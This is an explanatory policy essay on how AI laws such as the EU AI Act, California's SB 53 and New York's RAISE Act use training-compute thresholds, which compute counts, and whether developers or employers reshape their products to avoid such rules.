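Export controls limit the chips a developer can buy. Other laws cover the models it trains, and several of them take effect above a set amount of training compute. How closely such a threshold tracks a model's abilities depends on which compute the developer has to count, just as a fleet average depends on whether regulators count the emissions from generating electricity for electric cars.

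The table compares the main laws in December 2026 with the American order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The thresholds are total numbers of operations.

| Law | Threshold | What counts | Further conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10^25 | Pre-training, fine-tuning, private synthetic data and other work that makes the model more capable | Providers can contest the classification | In force |
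| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23, as a guide | Only compute that directly updates the model's parameters | The model must produce language, or images or video from text, and handle a wide range of tasks | In force |
| EU AI Act, firms that modify another firm's model | One third of the original model's compute, as a guide | Compute used for the modification | The modification must change the model significantly | In force |
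| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The original training run and later modifications | Some duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar to California | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training, but not the generation of synthetic data | Developers only had to report to the government | Revoked |

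A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is above the European threshold but below the main American ones. The revoked order set its threshold for biological models at a thousandth of its general one, presumably because a fairly small model trained on genetic data could help someone design a pathogen.

California's law requires every developer above the threshold to report serious safety incidents, among other duties. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

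The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have covered a model distilled from one above the threshold, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. That clause may not have survived, because amendments in 2026 brought the Act close to California's law, which has no such clause.

### Europe's three thresholds

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will apply the European thresholds. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

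The Commission set its threshold at 10^23 operations because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. It also considers what the model can do. A model trained only to play chess isn't a general-purpose model, even if its training took 10^24 operations. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 can still qualify if it handles a wide range of tasks well. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, follow copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

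Above 10^25 floating-point operations, a provider must also test its model for systemic risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed duties for high-risk AI systems but not for general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

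Passing 10^25 only creates a presumption that a model poses a systemic risk. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it has to supply the evidence and can't rely on safeguards it has added to a capable model. The Commission can also classify a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk if it finds the model equally capable or influential.

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model doesn't usually become its provider, unless the modification significantly changes the model. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original training compute as a sign of such a change. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff is 10^25. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of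 2 August deadline*.

A firm that becomes the new provider of an ordinary general-purpose model by modifying it is responsible only for its own changes. If the original model poses a systemic risk, the firm takes on all the duties for systemic-risk models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The one-third rule applies only to companies other than the model's original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the original provider's later work on a model never turns it into a new model. The provider must still keep track of the model's total training compute. If it trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and later adds 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning, the total passes 10^25 and the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission.

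### The Commission's review of its threshold

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold, which is a reason to lower it. But the Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, and these now use far more than 10^25 operations, which is a reason to raise it. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, estimates that the reinforcement learning alone for xAI's Grok 4 used about 10^26 operations.

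So far the political pressure has mostly been to raise the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

An internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). The note gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which would help officials classify capable models that use less compute. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, even though tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the coming months (*AI model providers' outdated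 regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September 2026 survey of compute rules, still gives 10^25 as the threshold in force. In an interview that month with Taiwan's Central News Agency, Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel predicted that hundreds of models would pass it in the next few years. If he is right and the Commission doesn't change the number, the threshold will no longer cover only a small group of leading models. Officials would then have to assess many more requests from providers who argue that their models are far from the most advanced.

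### How developers add up the operations

A developer can estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of data. For many language models,

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word in the training data. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. Another has only 600 million parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23. The smaller model is therefore above the line for general-purpose models and the larger one is below it.

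A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. An H100 chip can do 989 trillion operations per second, so 370,000 chip-hours at half that speed come to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. If a provider estimates 9 × 10^24, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so the model could be on either side of the threshold.

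Unlike American export rules, the European rules count an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers. So when DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic to train its V3 model, it reduced the cost of training but not the amount of compute counted under the European rules.

### Which work counts as training?

Developers also use compute outside the final training run, for example to try out designs, generate training data with other models, and build reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The Commission says providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it makes several exceptions.

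Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for a wider count that covers everything a developer spends on a project. They would exempt resources that others have released for free, and work that only reduces risks to society, so that developers have no reason to avoid that work.

| Activity | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
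|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Counts |
| Synthetic data that anyone can download | Doesn't count | Doesn't count if another developer released it |
| Failed experiments | Don't count | Count if they were part of the project |
| Training a teacher for distillation | Doesn't count | Counts, unless another developer released the teacher |
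| Training reward models | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Doesn't count | Doesn't count if it only reduces risk |

The Commission counts discarded data because the developer had to generate it to find the good samples. If a developer generates 100 solutions and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. One could make a similar argument about failed experiments, since a developer may need to try ten designs to find a good one, but the Commission leaves experiments out if they contribute only what people learn from them.

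Casper and colleagues warn that counting training compute too narrowly makes a capable model look cheap. For example, DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model cost less than $6 million, but that figure didn't include the cost of R1, a stronger model it used as a teacher to improve V3.

Adding the teacher's compute isn't straightforward either. DeepSeek built the published version of R1 on V3's pre-trained parameters, so a simple sum could count the same pre-training twice. A wide count also needs a way to divide the compute for research that benefits several models. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will be unclear and propose that developers submit itemised reports that auditors can check.

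The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, has recommended a narrower count of training compute that covers only the full training run and leaves out discarded versions of the model. This count would be easier to calculate but would also give the Forum's members lower totals.

### A teacher and a student

Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the formula above, this takes 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the European threshold. The developer then trains a student with about 33 billion parameters on the same number of tokens, which takes 2 × 10^24 operations. The student falls below the threshold unless regulators also count the compute used to train the teacher.

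The teacher may also have generated some of the student's training data. Generating a token takes a model about a third as many operations as training on one, so generating 1 trillion tokens adds 10^24 operations. If the developer keeps only one token in ten, the teacher has to generate 10 trillion tokens to supply 1 trillion, which raises the added compute to 10^25 operations.

| What the student's total includes | Operations | Above 10^25? |
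|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 2 × 10^24 | No |
| Its own training and 1 trillion tokens from the teacher | 3 × 10^24 | No |
| Its own training and 10 trillion tokens from the teacher, nine-tenths of them discarded | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Its own training and the teacher's training | 3.2 × 10^25 | Yes |

The Commission uses one of the first three rows, depending on where the data came from. The last row is the wider count that Casper and colleagues prefer, before adding the text the teacher wrote.

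Neither method measures the student's abilities well. If regulators count the teacher's compute, even a student small enough to run on a phone is above the threshold, because the teacher's 3 × 10^25 is enough on its own. If they don't, they leave out the main source of those abilities. The first version of New York's clause was a compromise that covered distilled models only if their compute cost more than $5 million.

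The result also changes if the student starts from existing parameters. The Commission counts the compute used to train any parameters a developer reuses, so the full 3 × 10^25 counts towards a student that begins with part of the teacher's network, but not towards one that learns only from the teacher's outputs.

The rules are also unclear when the same company makes both the teacher and the student. The guidelines treat everything a provider develops from a large pre-training run as one model, and mention distillation as a technique that makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. On a broad reading, the student is part of the teacher's life cycle and already counts as a systemic risk. The rule on teacher compute would then matter mainly when the student has its own pre-training run or comes from another company. The Court of Justice of the European Union would have the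 final say on this.

### How models improve without a much higher count

When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, according to an article by Epoch AI, a research institute, and policy staff at Google DeepMind. Training compute was then a reasonable guide to capability. Developers can now improve a model in more ways that add little or nothing to its total training compute.

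One is to find a better algorithm. Under the European rules, the research behind it doesn't count.

Another is training in reasoning, which teaches a model to work through a problem in steps. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard maths problems. The extra training probably used less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. These compute figures are guesses, and o1 also uses more compute for each answer, so not all of the improvement came from training.

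In a second example, the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a maths competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as its pre-training. If another company had done this training, the compute used would have been below the Commission's one-third guide, though officials could still have found the change significant.

Developers do count compute used for reinforcement learning, but each operation gets the same weight as one in pre-training, even if it improves the model far more. Total compute should understate the effect of reinforcement learning less if developers keep expanding it, because it will make up more of the total. The gains may also get smaller. By Ord's estimate, xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training, but this doesn't seem to have improved its performance significantly. A small amount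 of reasoning training may therefore improve a model considerably, while a large amount is expensive and more likely to take the model over a compute threshold.

Distillation can save much more. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. That result may not carry over to today's models, which do a much wider range of tasks. Large companies now distil models routinely. Meta, for example, used its largest Llama 4 model to train the smaller ones.

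Generating synthetic data can also take a large share of the compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about a quarter of the pre-training budget. The European total would include this compute if the data was private, but the total under the revoked American order would not. Epoch AI adds that developers also use models to select data and build practice tasks for other models, and it is harder to say how much of this compute belongs in the count.

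Reward models can also greatly improve what an AI system can do. OpenAI's researchers credited them with much of one system's gold-medal-level performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Commission does not count the compute used to train reward models.

Finally, a company can give a finished model better tools without adding to its training compute. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a model a much better programmer by letting it use outside software and databases while it writes code.

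### More computation for each answer

A model can also use more compute on each answer, by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and choosing the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimates from earlier research that using ten times as much compute per answer often helps as much as using three to ten times as much in pre-training. He suggests a rule of thumb:

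effective powers of ten = powers of ten in pre-training + 0.7 × powers of ten of extra inference.

If a model trained with 10^24 operations uses 10,000 times the usual compute on a question, the rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model then performs about as well as one trained with 6 × 10^26 operations, which Ord rounds to 10^27. Only the 10^24 training operations count towards the threshold.

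Repeated attempts help only up to a point. Suppose a model solves a maths problem once in every 100 attempts, and a computer can check its answers. With 100 attempts it has a 63% chance of finding the solution, and with 1,000 it almost certainly will, so further attempts add almost nothing. More attempts also don't help a weaker model that can never solve the problem.

Ord makes the same point about real models. With many methods, performance reaches a plateau that extra inference can't raise, so a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in compute. Better methods can raise the plateau. OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. But o3 was also a better model, which supports Ord's view that raising the plateau takes substantial research as well as more compute.

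Extra inference helps most with problems that take people a long time or have answers that are easy to check, such as maths and programming. But a company that uses 100 times as much compute per answer can serve only a hundredth as many requests with the same chips. A weak model could therefore match a much stronger one on a few important problems long before it could do so for millions of users.

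Ord softened his conclusion in 2025. In the first paper he wrote that extra inference could break the whole approach of regulating by training compute. In the later report, for the research centre GovAI, he says it "complicates" the approach, and that regulators needn't abandon thresholds. Models trained with a lot of compute benefit from extra inference too, so the most capable ones will probably still be above the threshold. Epoch AI, like Heim and Koessler, sees training compute as a first filter, but one that may miss more models as training methods change.

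Ansari finds that neither the European threshold nor the revoked American one accounts for inference. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, does have them consider inference when they assess their most advanced models. But this applies only to models that already count as systemic risks.

Extra inference counts in Europe if a developer uses it to make private training data. For example, a developer can let a model reason at length about problems, train it to give equally good answers more quickly, and repeat this with the improved model. DeepMind used a similar method to train AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play the board game Go far better than any human. Ord doubts whether the method will work as well for language models, but the operations would add to the developer's total. They would not count if a customer paid for the same model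 to reason about the same problems and nobody trained on the answers.

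## Have AI developers changed what they build because of these laws?

Reasoning training, distillation and extra inference would all help a company that wanted to stay below a compute threshold, but they would also help one that wanted to spend less on training, because computing is the largest cost of developing a leading model. Epoch AI points out that the smaller models distillation produces are also faster and cheaper to run.

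It is harder to tell whether a compute threshold has changed what AI developers build than it was to detect carmakers' response to Japan's weight-based fuel-economy standard. Carmakers don't normally add 110 kg to a car to save money, so when cars clustered at the weights where the standard loosened, the rule was the obvious explanation. A compute threshold rewards developers for using less compute, which they already want to do, so a model that stays below the threshold may not have been designed to avoid the law.

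### How much does a threshold add to the incentive?

In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), the AI policy writer Dean Ball compares compute thresholds with the Dodd-Frank Act, an American law that regulates banks differently depending on their capital. A bank that stays small to avoid stricter rules gives up growth, but a developer that uses less compute saves money, so Ball thinks thresholds strengthen an existing push for efficiency. He gives the example of a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly an eighteenth of the parameters.

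That example shows how quickly developers were economising, but the European duties hadn't begun, so it doesn't show that the law added anything.

The usual reply is that complying with the rules costs little compared with training a leading model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that compute and cost are so closely linked that a threshold mostly affects companies that can afford the required tests. The article doesn't estimate the cost of compliance, and there doesn't seem to be a reliable public figure.

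Both arguments can be right, because the incentive depends on how close a developer is to the threshold. Anthropic spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took about 3.4 × 10^25 operations by Epoch's estimate. At that rate, 10^24 operations cost very roughly $1 million. If compliance costs $2 million per model, a developer planning to use 1.1 × 10^25 operations could drop just below the European threshold of 10^25 and save $1 million in computing and $2 million in compliance. The law would triple its saving, from $1 million to $3 million. A developer planning to use 5 × 10^25 operations would save $40 million in computing and the same $2 million in compliance. The law would increase that developer's saving by only 5%, and the developer would have to give up four-fifths of its training compute.

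Besides the money developers spend on compliance, safety tests can delay a release, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its turnover. These burdens would also give developers with models further above the threshold a reason to avoid the rules, but the clearest signs of avoidance should be among models that would otherwise have ended up slightly above it.

### Looking for models just below the threshold

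If developers were avoiding the European threshold, models should cluster just below 10^25 FLOP, with a gap just above it. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 33 models that had probably reached the threshold by mid-2025. Six of them are estimated at between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. This is slight evidence against avoidance, but developers announced all six before the European duties took effect in August 2025.

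The estimates are also too rough for this test. Few developers publish their training compute. According to Heim and Koessler, only one model available in the EU in July 2024 had an official figure above 10^25, and researchers had to estimate the rest. Epoch rates nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. It also found 22 more models that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't rule out.

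When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch often estimates it from the model's scores on standard tests. It checked this method on models whose compute was known. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Known training compute | Estimate from test scores |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
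| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

Qwen-2.5 72B was below the European threshold, but the estimate puts it above. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. If Ito and Sallee had known the weights of Japanese cars only this roughly, a 1,520 kg car might have appeared in their data at anything from 690 to 3,340 kg, and they would have seen no bunching.

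Estimating training compute from test scores is especially unhelpful for finding avoidance. If a developer stops at 9 × 10^24 operations and makes up for it with better methods, its model will score like one trained with more compute, so the estimate will probably put it above the threshold. Epoch doesn't use this method for reasoning models, because their scores may relate differently to training compute.

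Even exact compute figures might not show whether developers are avoiding the threshold, because there are so few models. Past data suggest that each tenfold range of training compute near the top contains roughly the same number of models. If 40 models fall between 10^24 and 10^25, only about six should be within 30% of 10^25. If avoidance doubled that number, it would add about six models, whereas Ito and Sallee found 285 extra vehicle versions at a single weight step.

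Regulators can ask developers for their own figures, but those have problems too. Because the Commission allows an error of 30%, a developer that used 1.1 × 10^25 operations could report 9 × 10^24. If many developers relabelled their models this way, the official figures would show a cluster below the threshold although nobody had trained a smaller model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the regimes it reviews has an independent technical way to check reported compute.

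### Comparing the count with a forecast

Another approach is to predict how many models would pass the threshold without the law and compare that with the actual number. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) contains a forecast that might serve this purpose. It assumes that total AI compute will grow about fourfold a year, that 30 to 40% of it will go to training released models, and that this share will be divided among models of different sizes much as it was from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

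| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020 to 2023, the actual counts all fell within the 90% intervals. But they had fitted the method to data from those years, so this was an easier test than predicting future counts.

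Kumar and Manning say the rules might discourage companies from releasing models above a threshold, but their forecast doesn't include this effect. A much lower count than they predicted could therefore be a sign of avoidance. But if 77 models would have passed 10^25 by the end of 2026 and the law kept 20 of them below it, the remaining 57 would still be within the forecast's range. Counts will also differ because researchers disagree about what to include. Epoch, for instance, doesn't list fine-tuned versions of the same model separately.

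Leading developers don't normally keep their models below 10^25. Epoch's list of models above that threshold includes some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and Bertuzzi expected tens more models to pass it in 2026. Any avoidance is more likely among smaller developers, or those whose models would only just have crossed the threshold.

### Before and after, inside and outside Europe

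Researchers could also look for a change when a law takes effect. EU lawmakers agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Between those dates, around September 2024, developers found much better ways to train models to reason. The timing of a shift from pre-training to later stages of training would therefore be consistent with a response to the law, even if the law didn't cause it.

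Comparing markets is hard because developers usually sell the same model around the world. Nvidia could make a slower chip for China, but a separate European model with less training compute would require its own training run. Kumar and Manning point out that the European rules wouldn't apply to a model available only in China, so researchers could compare developers who sell in the EU with Chinese developers who don't. But American chip limits give those Chinese developers a separate reason to save compute. Companies can also respond to the rules by withholding a model from Europe, which wouldn't change its training compute.

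No published study appears to test for bunching at these thresholds or otherwise isolate the laws' effect on training compute. The evidence is therefore much weaker than for Japanese cars or Nvidia's chips, and it can't rule out small effects.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 looks like the kind of case Ball had in mind. OpenAI had used more training compute for each new generation of GPT, but it probably used less for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5.

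Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a commercial explanation. New reasoning training methods let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later stages could get the same result by cutting pre-training to $20 million and still spending $2 million on later stages.

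This doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch, that would have taken more experiments, and more time and high-quality data than OpenAI had. OpenAI was under pressure because Anthropic's models were better at programming, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably saw GPT-4.5's weaker programming as "a big disaster".

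OpenAI's total spending on computing for research was also rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so it probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included. The European rules mostly don't count experiments, so on paper OpenAI had moved compute out of the category that regulators count. But it already had a strong reason to experiment. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, before the European duties began.

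The thresholds also make a legal motive unlikely, because OpenAI probably gained no exemption by using less compute. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 used about 6.4 × 10^25 operations, so GPT-5 would have needed about 84% less training compute to fall below the European threshold. GPT-5 was probably above it, since Epoch puts even the older GPT-4o at nearly four times the threshold, though a cut that large is possible on Epoch's rough numbers. In the United States, President Trump had already revoked the executive order, and California's law hadn't yet taken effect.

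Epoch's account is an outside estimate, and OpenAI may have had reasons it didn't share. A good estimate of GPT-6's training compute would help to test the account. Epoch expected OpenAI to use more training compute for GPT-6 than for GPT-4.5 once it had learned to use the new methods at a larger scale. If the law had been the main reason for the cut, OpenAI should have kept training compute low, because the Commission's power to impose fines began in August 2026.

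### What companies have said

Internal documents would be better evidence of motive. No developer seems to have said publicly that it kept a model below a threshold to avoid the rules. That isn't strong evidence that none has done so, because the Commission can classify a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, and an admission might prompt it to do so.

A 2025 lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, does predict that companies would try to stay under the compute threshold if a draft rule were adopted. The rule would have added the compute used to modify a model to the compute used for the original. A company might then decide against a small safety improvement because the extra compute would push the model's total over 10^25 floating-point operations.

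If a model has used 9.95 × 10^24 operations, fine-tuning that adds 1% takes it to about 1.005 × 10^25. The one-third guide in the Commission's final guidelines makes it less likely that outside firms will pass 10^25 through such a small addition, but the original developer still has to count the computation used in its own later work.

This is a plausible prediction from a paper that also recommends that the Commission raise the threshold to 10^26 and stop counting compute for synthetic data. The paper doesn't identify a company that has skipped a safety improvement for this reason.

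### Models that companies call open

Some AI rules depend on how a company releases or uses its product. The EU AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some duties, mainly keeping technical documentation for regulators and giving information to firms that build on the model. To qualify, the provider must let people use, change and share the model freely, and publish the model's parameters and information about its design and use. It must still follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. *Position* (2025), a paper on how the Act affects AI researchers, notes that the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

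A developer has switched its method of release if it publishes a model's parameters under a free licence to get the exemption and would otherwise have kept them private. If it keeps its restrictions and calls the model open, it has only relabelled the model.

There is good evidence that companies use the label "open source" loosely. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) examined 40 text models and six image models whose makers described them as open. It rated each model as open, partly open or closed on 14 points, including its training data, documentation and licence. Many were at best "open weight", meaning people could download the parameters but learn little about how the company had made the model. Meta, for example, introduced Llama 2 and Llama 3 as open source, but the European Open Source AI Index, updated in August 2026, still rates very little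 about Llama as open except the parameters.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned that the exemption would make the "open source" label more attractive by offering a way to avoid documentation. But companies were using the label loosely long before the EU AI Act. The website that carries Liesenfeld's *Open-washing and the EU AI act* (2024) traces the practice to 2018, when Google marketed its BERT language model as open source. Meta made the same claim for Llama 2 in July 2023, before EU lawmakers had agreed on the Act. The exemption can't have started the practice, though it may encourage companies to continue it.

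Calling a model open does not by itself qualify it for the exemption. According to the lobbying paper, Llama 4's licence is too restrictive to qualify. Some versions of Llama would have been too large to qualify under any licence. Epoch estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, nearly four times the threshold for systemic risk. Companies that call such models open presumably want good publicity, outside developers and favourable treatment from politicians more than the exemption.

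The exemption could still change what smaller developers release. According to the lobbying paper, licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, meet the Act's test. A company could release a model's parameters under such a licence without publishing the training data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse worry about this because the parameters are the part of a model that outsiders find hardest to interpret. The release would be a real change, since anyone could use and adapt the model, but the company would have disclosed little about how it made it.

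To test whether the exemption causes this switching, researchers could check whether developers of models trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations replaced restrictive licences with free ones around August 2025. They would also need to compare developers that sell in Europe with those that don't, because competition from other free models gives all developers a reason to loosen their licences.

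### Software too simple to count as AI

The AI Act applies only to software that meets its definition of an AI system. That definition depends mainly on whether the software works out for itself how to turn its inputs into predictions, decisions or other outputs. In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the definition, separate from its guidelines on general-purpose models. They aren't binding, but they place several kinds of software outside the Act, including:

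- programs that speed up or approximate established mathematical optimisation methods
- basic data processing, such as sorting a database or summarising sales figures
- programs that apply fixed rules of thumb, such as some older chess programs
- very simple predictions, such as using a past average as the forecast for next year

The first category matters to lenders because the guidelines give linear and logistic regression as examples. Banks have long used logistic regression to estimate the probability that a borrower will repay, based on a weighted sum of factors. The Act treats checks on people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. A bank whose scoring method fell outside the Act's definition of AI would avoid the duties for high-risk systems. However, the guidelines mention regression while discussing optimisation, and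 they also treat many systems that learn from data as AI, so it isn't clear whether credit scores based on regression are excluded.

A bank that already uses regression only has to argue that its method is too simple to count as AI under the Act. A bank that replaced a more complex model with regression would be switching technologies, and its predictions might get worse. Suppose a bank has €1 billion in loans, and the simpler method raises its annual losses from 2% to 2.2%. The switch would cost €2 million a year. If complying with the Act costs €500,000 a year, it would be cheaper for the bank to keep the complex model and comply.

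It is still unclear whether any lenders or insurers have simplified their methods for this reason. Seeking an exclusion is usually cheaper than rebuilding a model that works, and the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so they have had little reason to rebuild so far. A lender that moved to a simpler model for loans in Europe but kept the more complex one elsewhere would be good evidence of switching.

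### Tools that leave the decision to a person

Better data is available on New York City's hiring law, though mainly on compliance. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen or rank job applicants. Employers must have an independent auditor check the software for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

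FairNow's *What Is the NYC AI Hiring Law?* says that the law covers a hiring tool only if an employer uses its output, such as a score, as the only or most important criterion, or to override a human decision. An employer can therefore avoid the audit if a recruiter considers the score alongside other information and gives it no more weight than anything else.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked whether 391 employers were following the law. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%). Researchers from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports worked on the project and concluded that the law was falling far short of its goals, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

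An outsider who finds no audit report can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law, which is why the study calls the result "null compliance". Some employers may be exempt because they don't use hiring software or use it only as one factor among several. Each employer largely decides for itself whether the law applies, and it doesn't have to publish that decision.

Later evidence suggests that some employers weren't complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, whereas the city's agency had found one. A sample of 32 companies is too small to give a reliable rate for the whole city. But if the agency misses most violations, employers have little reason to change their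 tools or even their paperwork, despite fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

These counts don't measure whether the law has changed how employers choose people. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, and a recruiter reads only the 50 applications that the software ranks highest. The recruiter makes the final choice, but the software has in effect rejected the other 950 people. An employer that describes the ranking as advice while its recruiters still read only the top 50 has just relabelled the tool. Its way of hiring has changed if recruiters start reading all 1,000 applications and often choose people with low scores.

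Employers' own records could show whether the law changed how recruiters use applicants' scores. If recruiters interviewed many more low-scoring applicants after July 2023 than before, and recruiters at the same companies' offices in other cities did not, the law would be the likely cause. The student investigators looked for public reports and notices, which can't show whether this happened.

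## How can a rule be written to limit unwanted switching?

In practice, New York's hiring law lets employers decide whether it covers their software. If the duty to audit depended on records of whom recruiters interviewed, employers could not avoid it by describing the tool differently. Vehicle regulators have tried this approach, along with several others that reduce what firms gain by switching.

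### Reward what drivers do

California eventually gave fast-refuelling credits for the battery swaps drivers made, rather than for a car's ability to swap batteries. In Europe, officials used fuel-meter readings to correct the share of electric driving they assume for plug-in hybrids. But every car with the same electric range still gets the same assumed share, so a maker gains nothing by persuading its customers to plug in.

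Regulators could instead use the share of driving that each maker's customers do on electricity. A car that emits 150 grams per kilometre on its engine would then count as 75 grams if that share were half, and as about 110 if it were 27%. The maker would have a reason to include a home charger in the price, or to sell fewer cars to companies whose employees never charge them.

The main drawback of rating cars by their performance on the road is delay. Europe's first fuel data appeared more than two years after the cars were registered, so a maker might learn its rating long after designing the car. The rating would also depend on how people drive, which the maker can only partly influence. And if officials measure only a sample, makers will focus on improving the results of the cars in it. California's swap rule, for example, let a few busy cars earn the extra credit for a whole fleet.

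### Limit the bonus and end it gradually

A cap limits how much a generous credit can weaken a standard. Congress let the ethanol credit raise a maker's average fuel economy by at most 1.2 miles per gallon, and the European Union limited the total benefit of its later multiplier to 7.5 grams per kilometre. But a maker at the cap gets no further bonus for selling another favoured car. A cap therefore suits a regulator who wants a few early sales to start a market, but not one who wants the bonus to keep sales growing.

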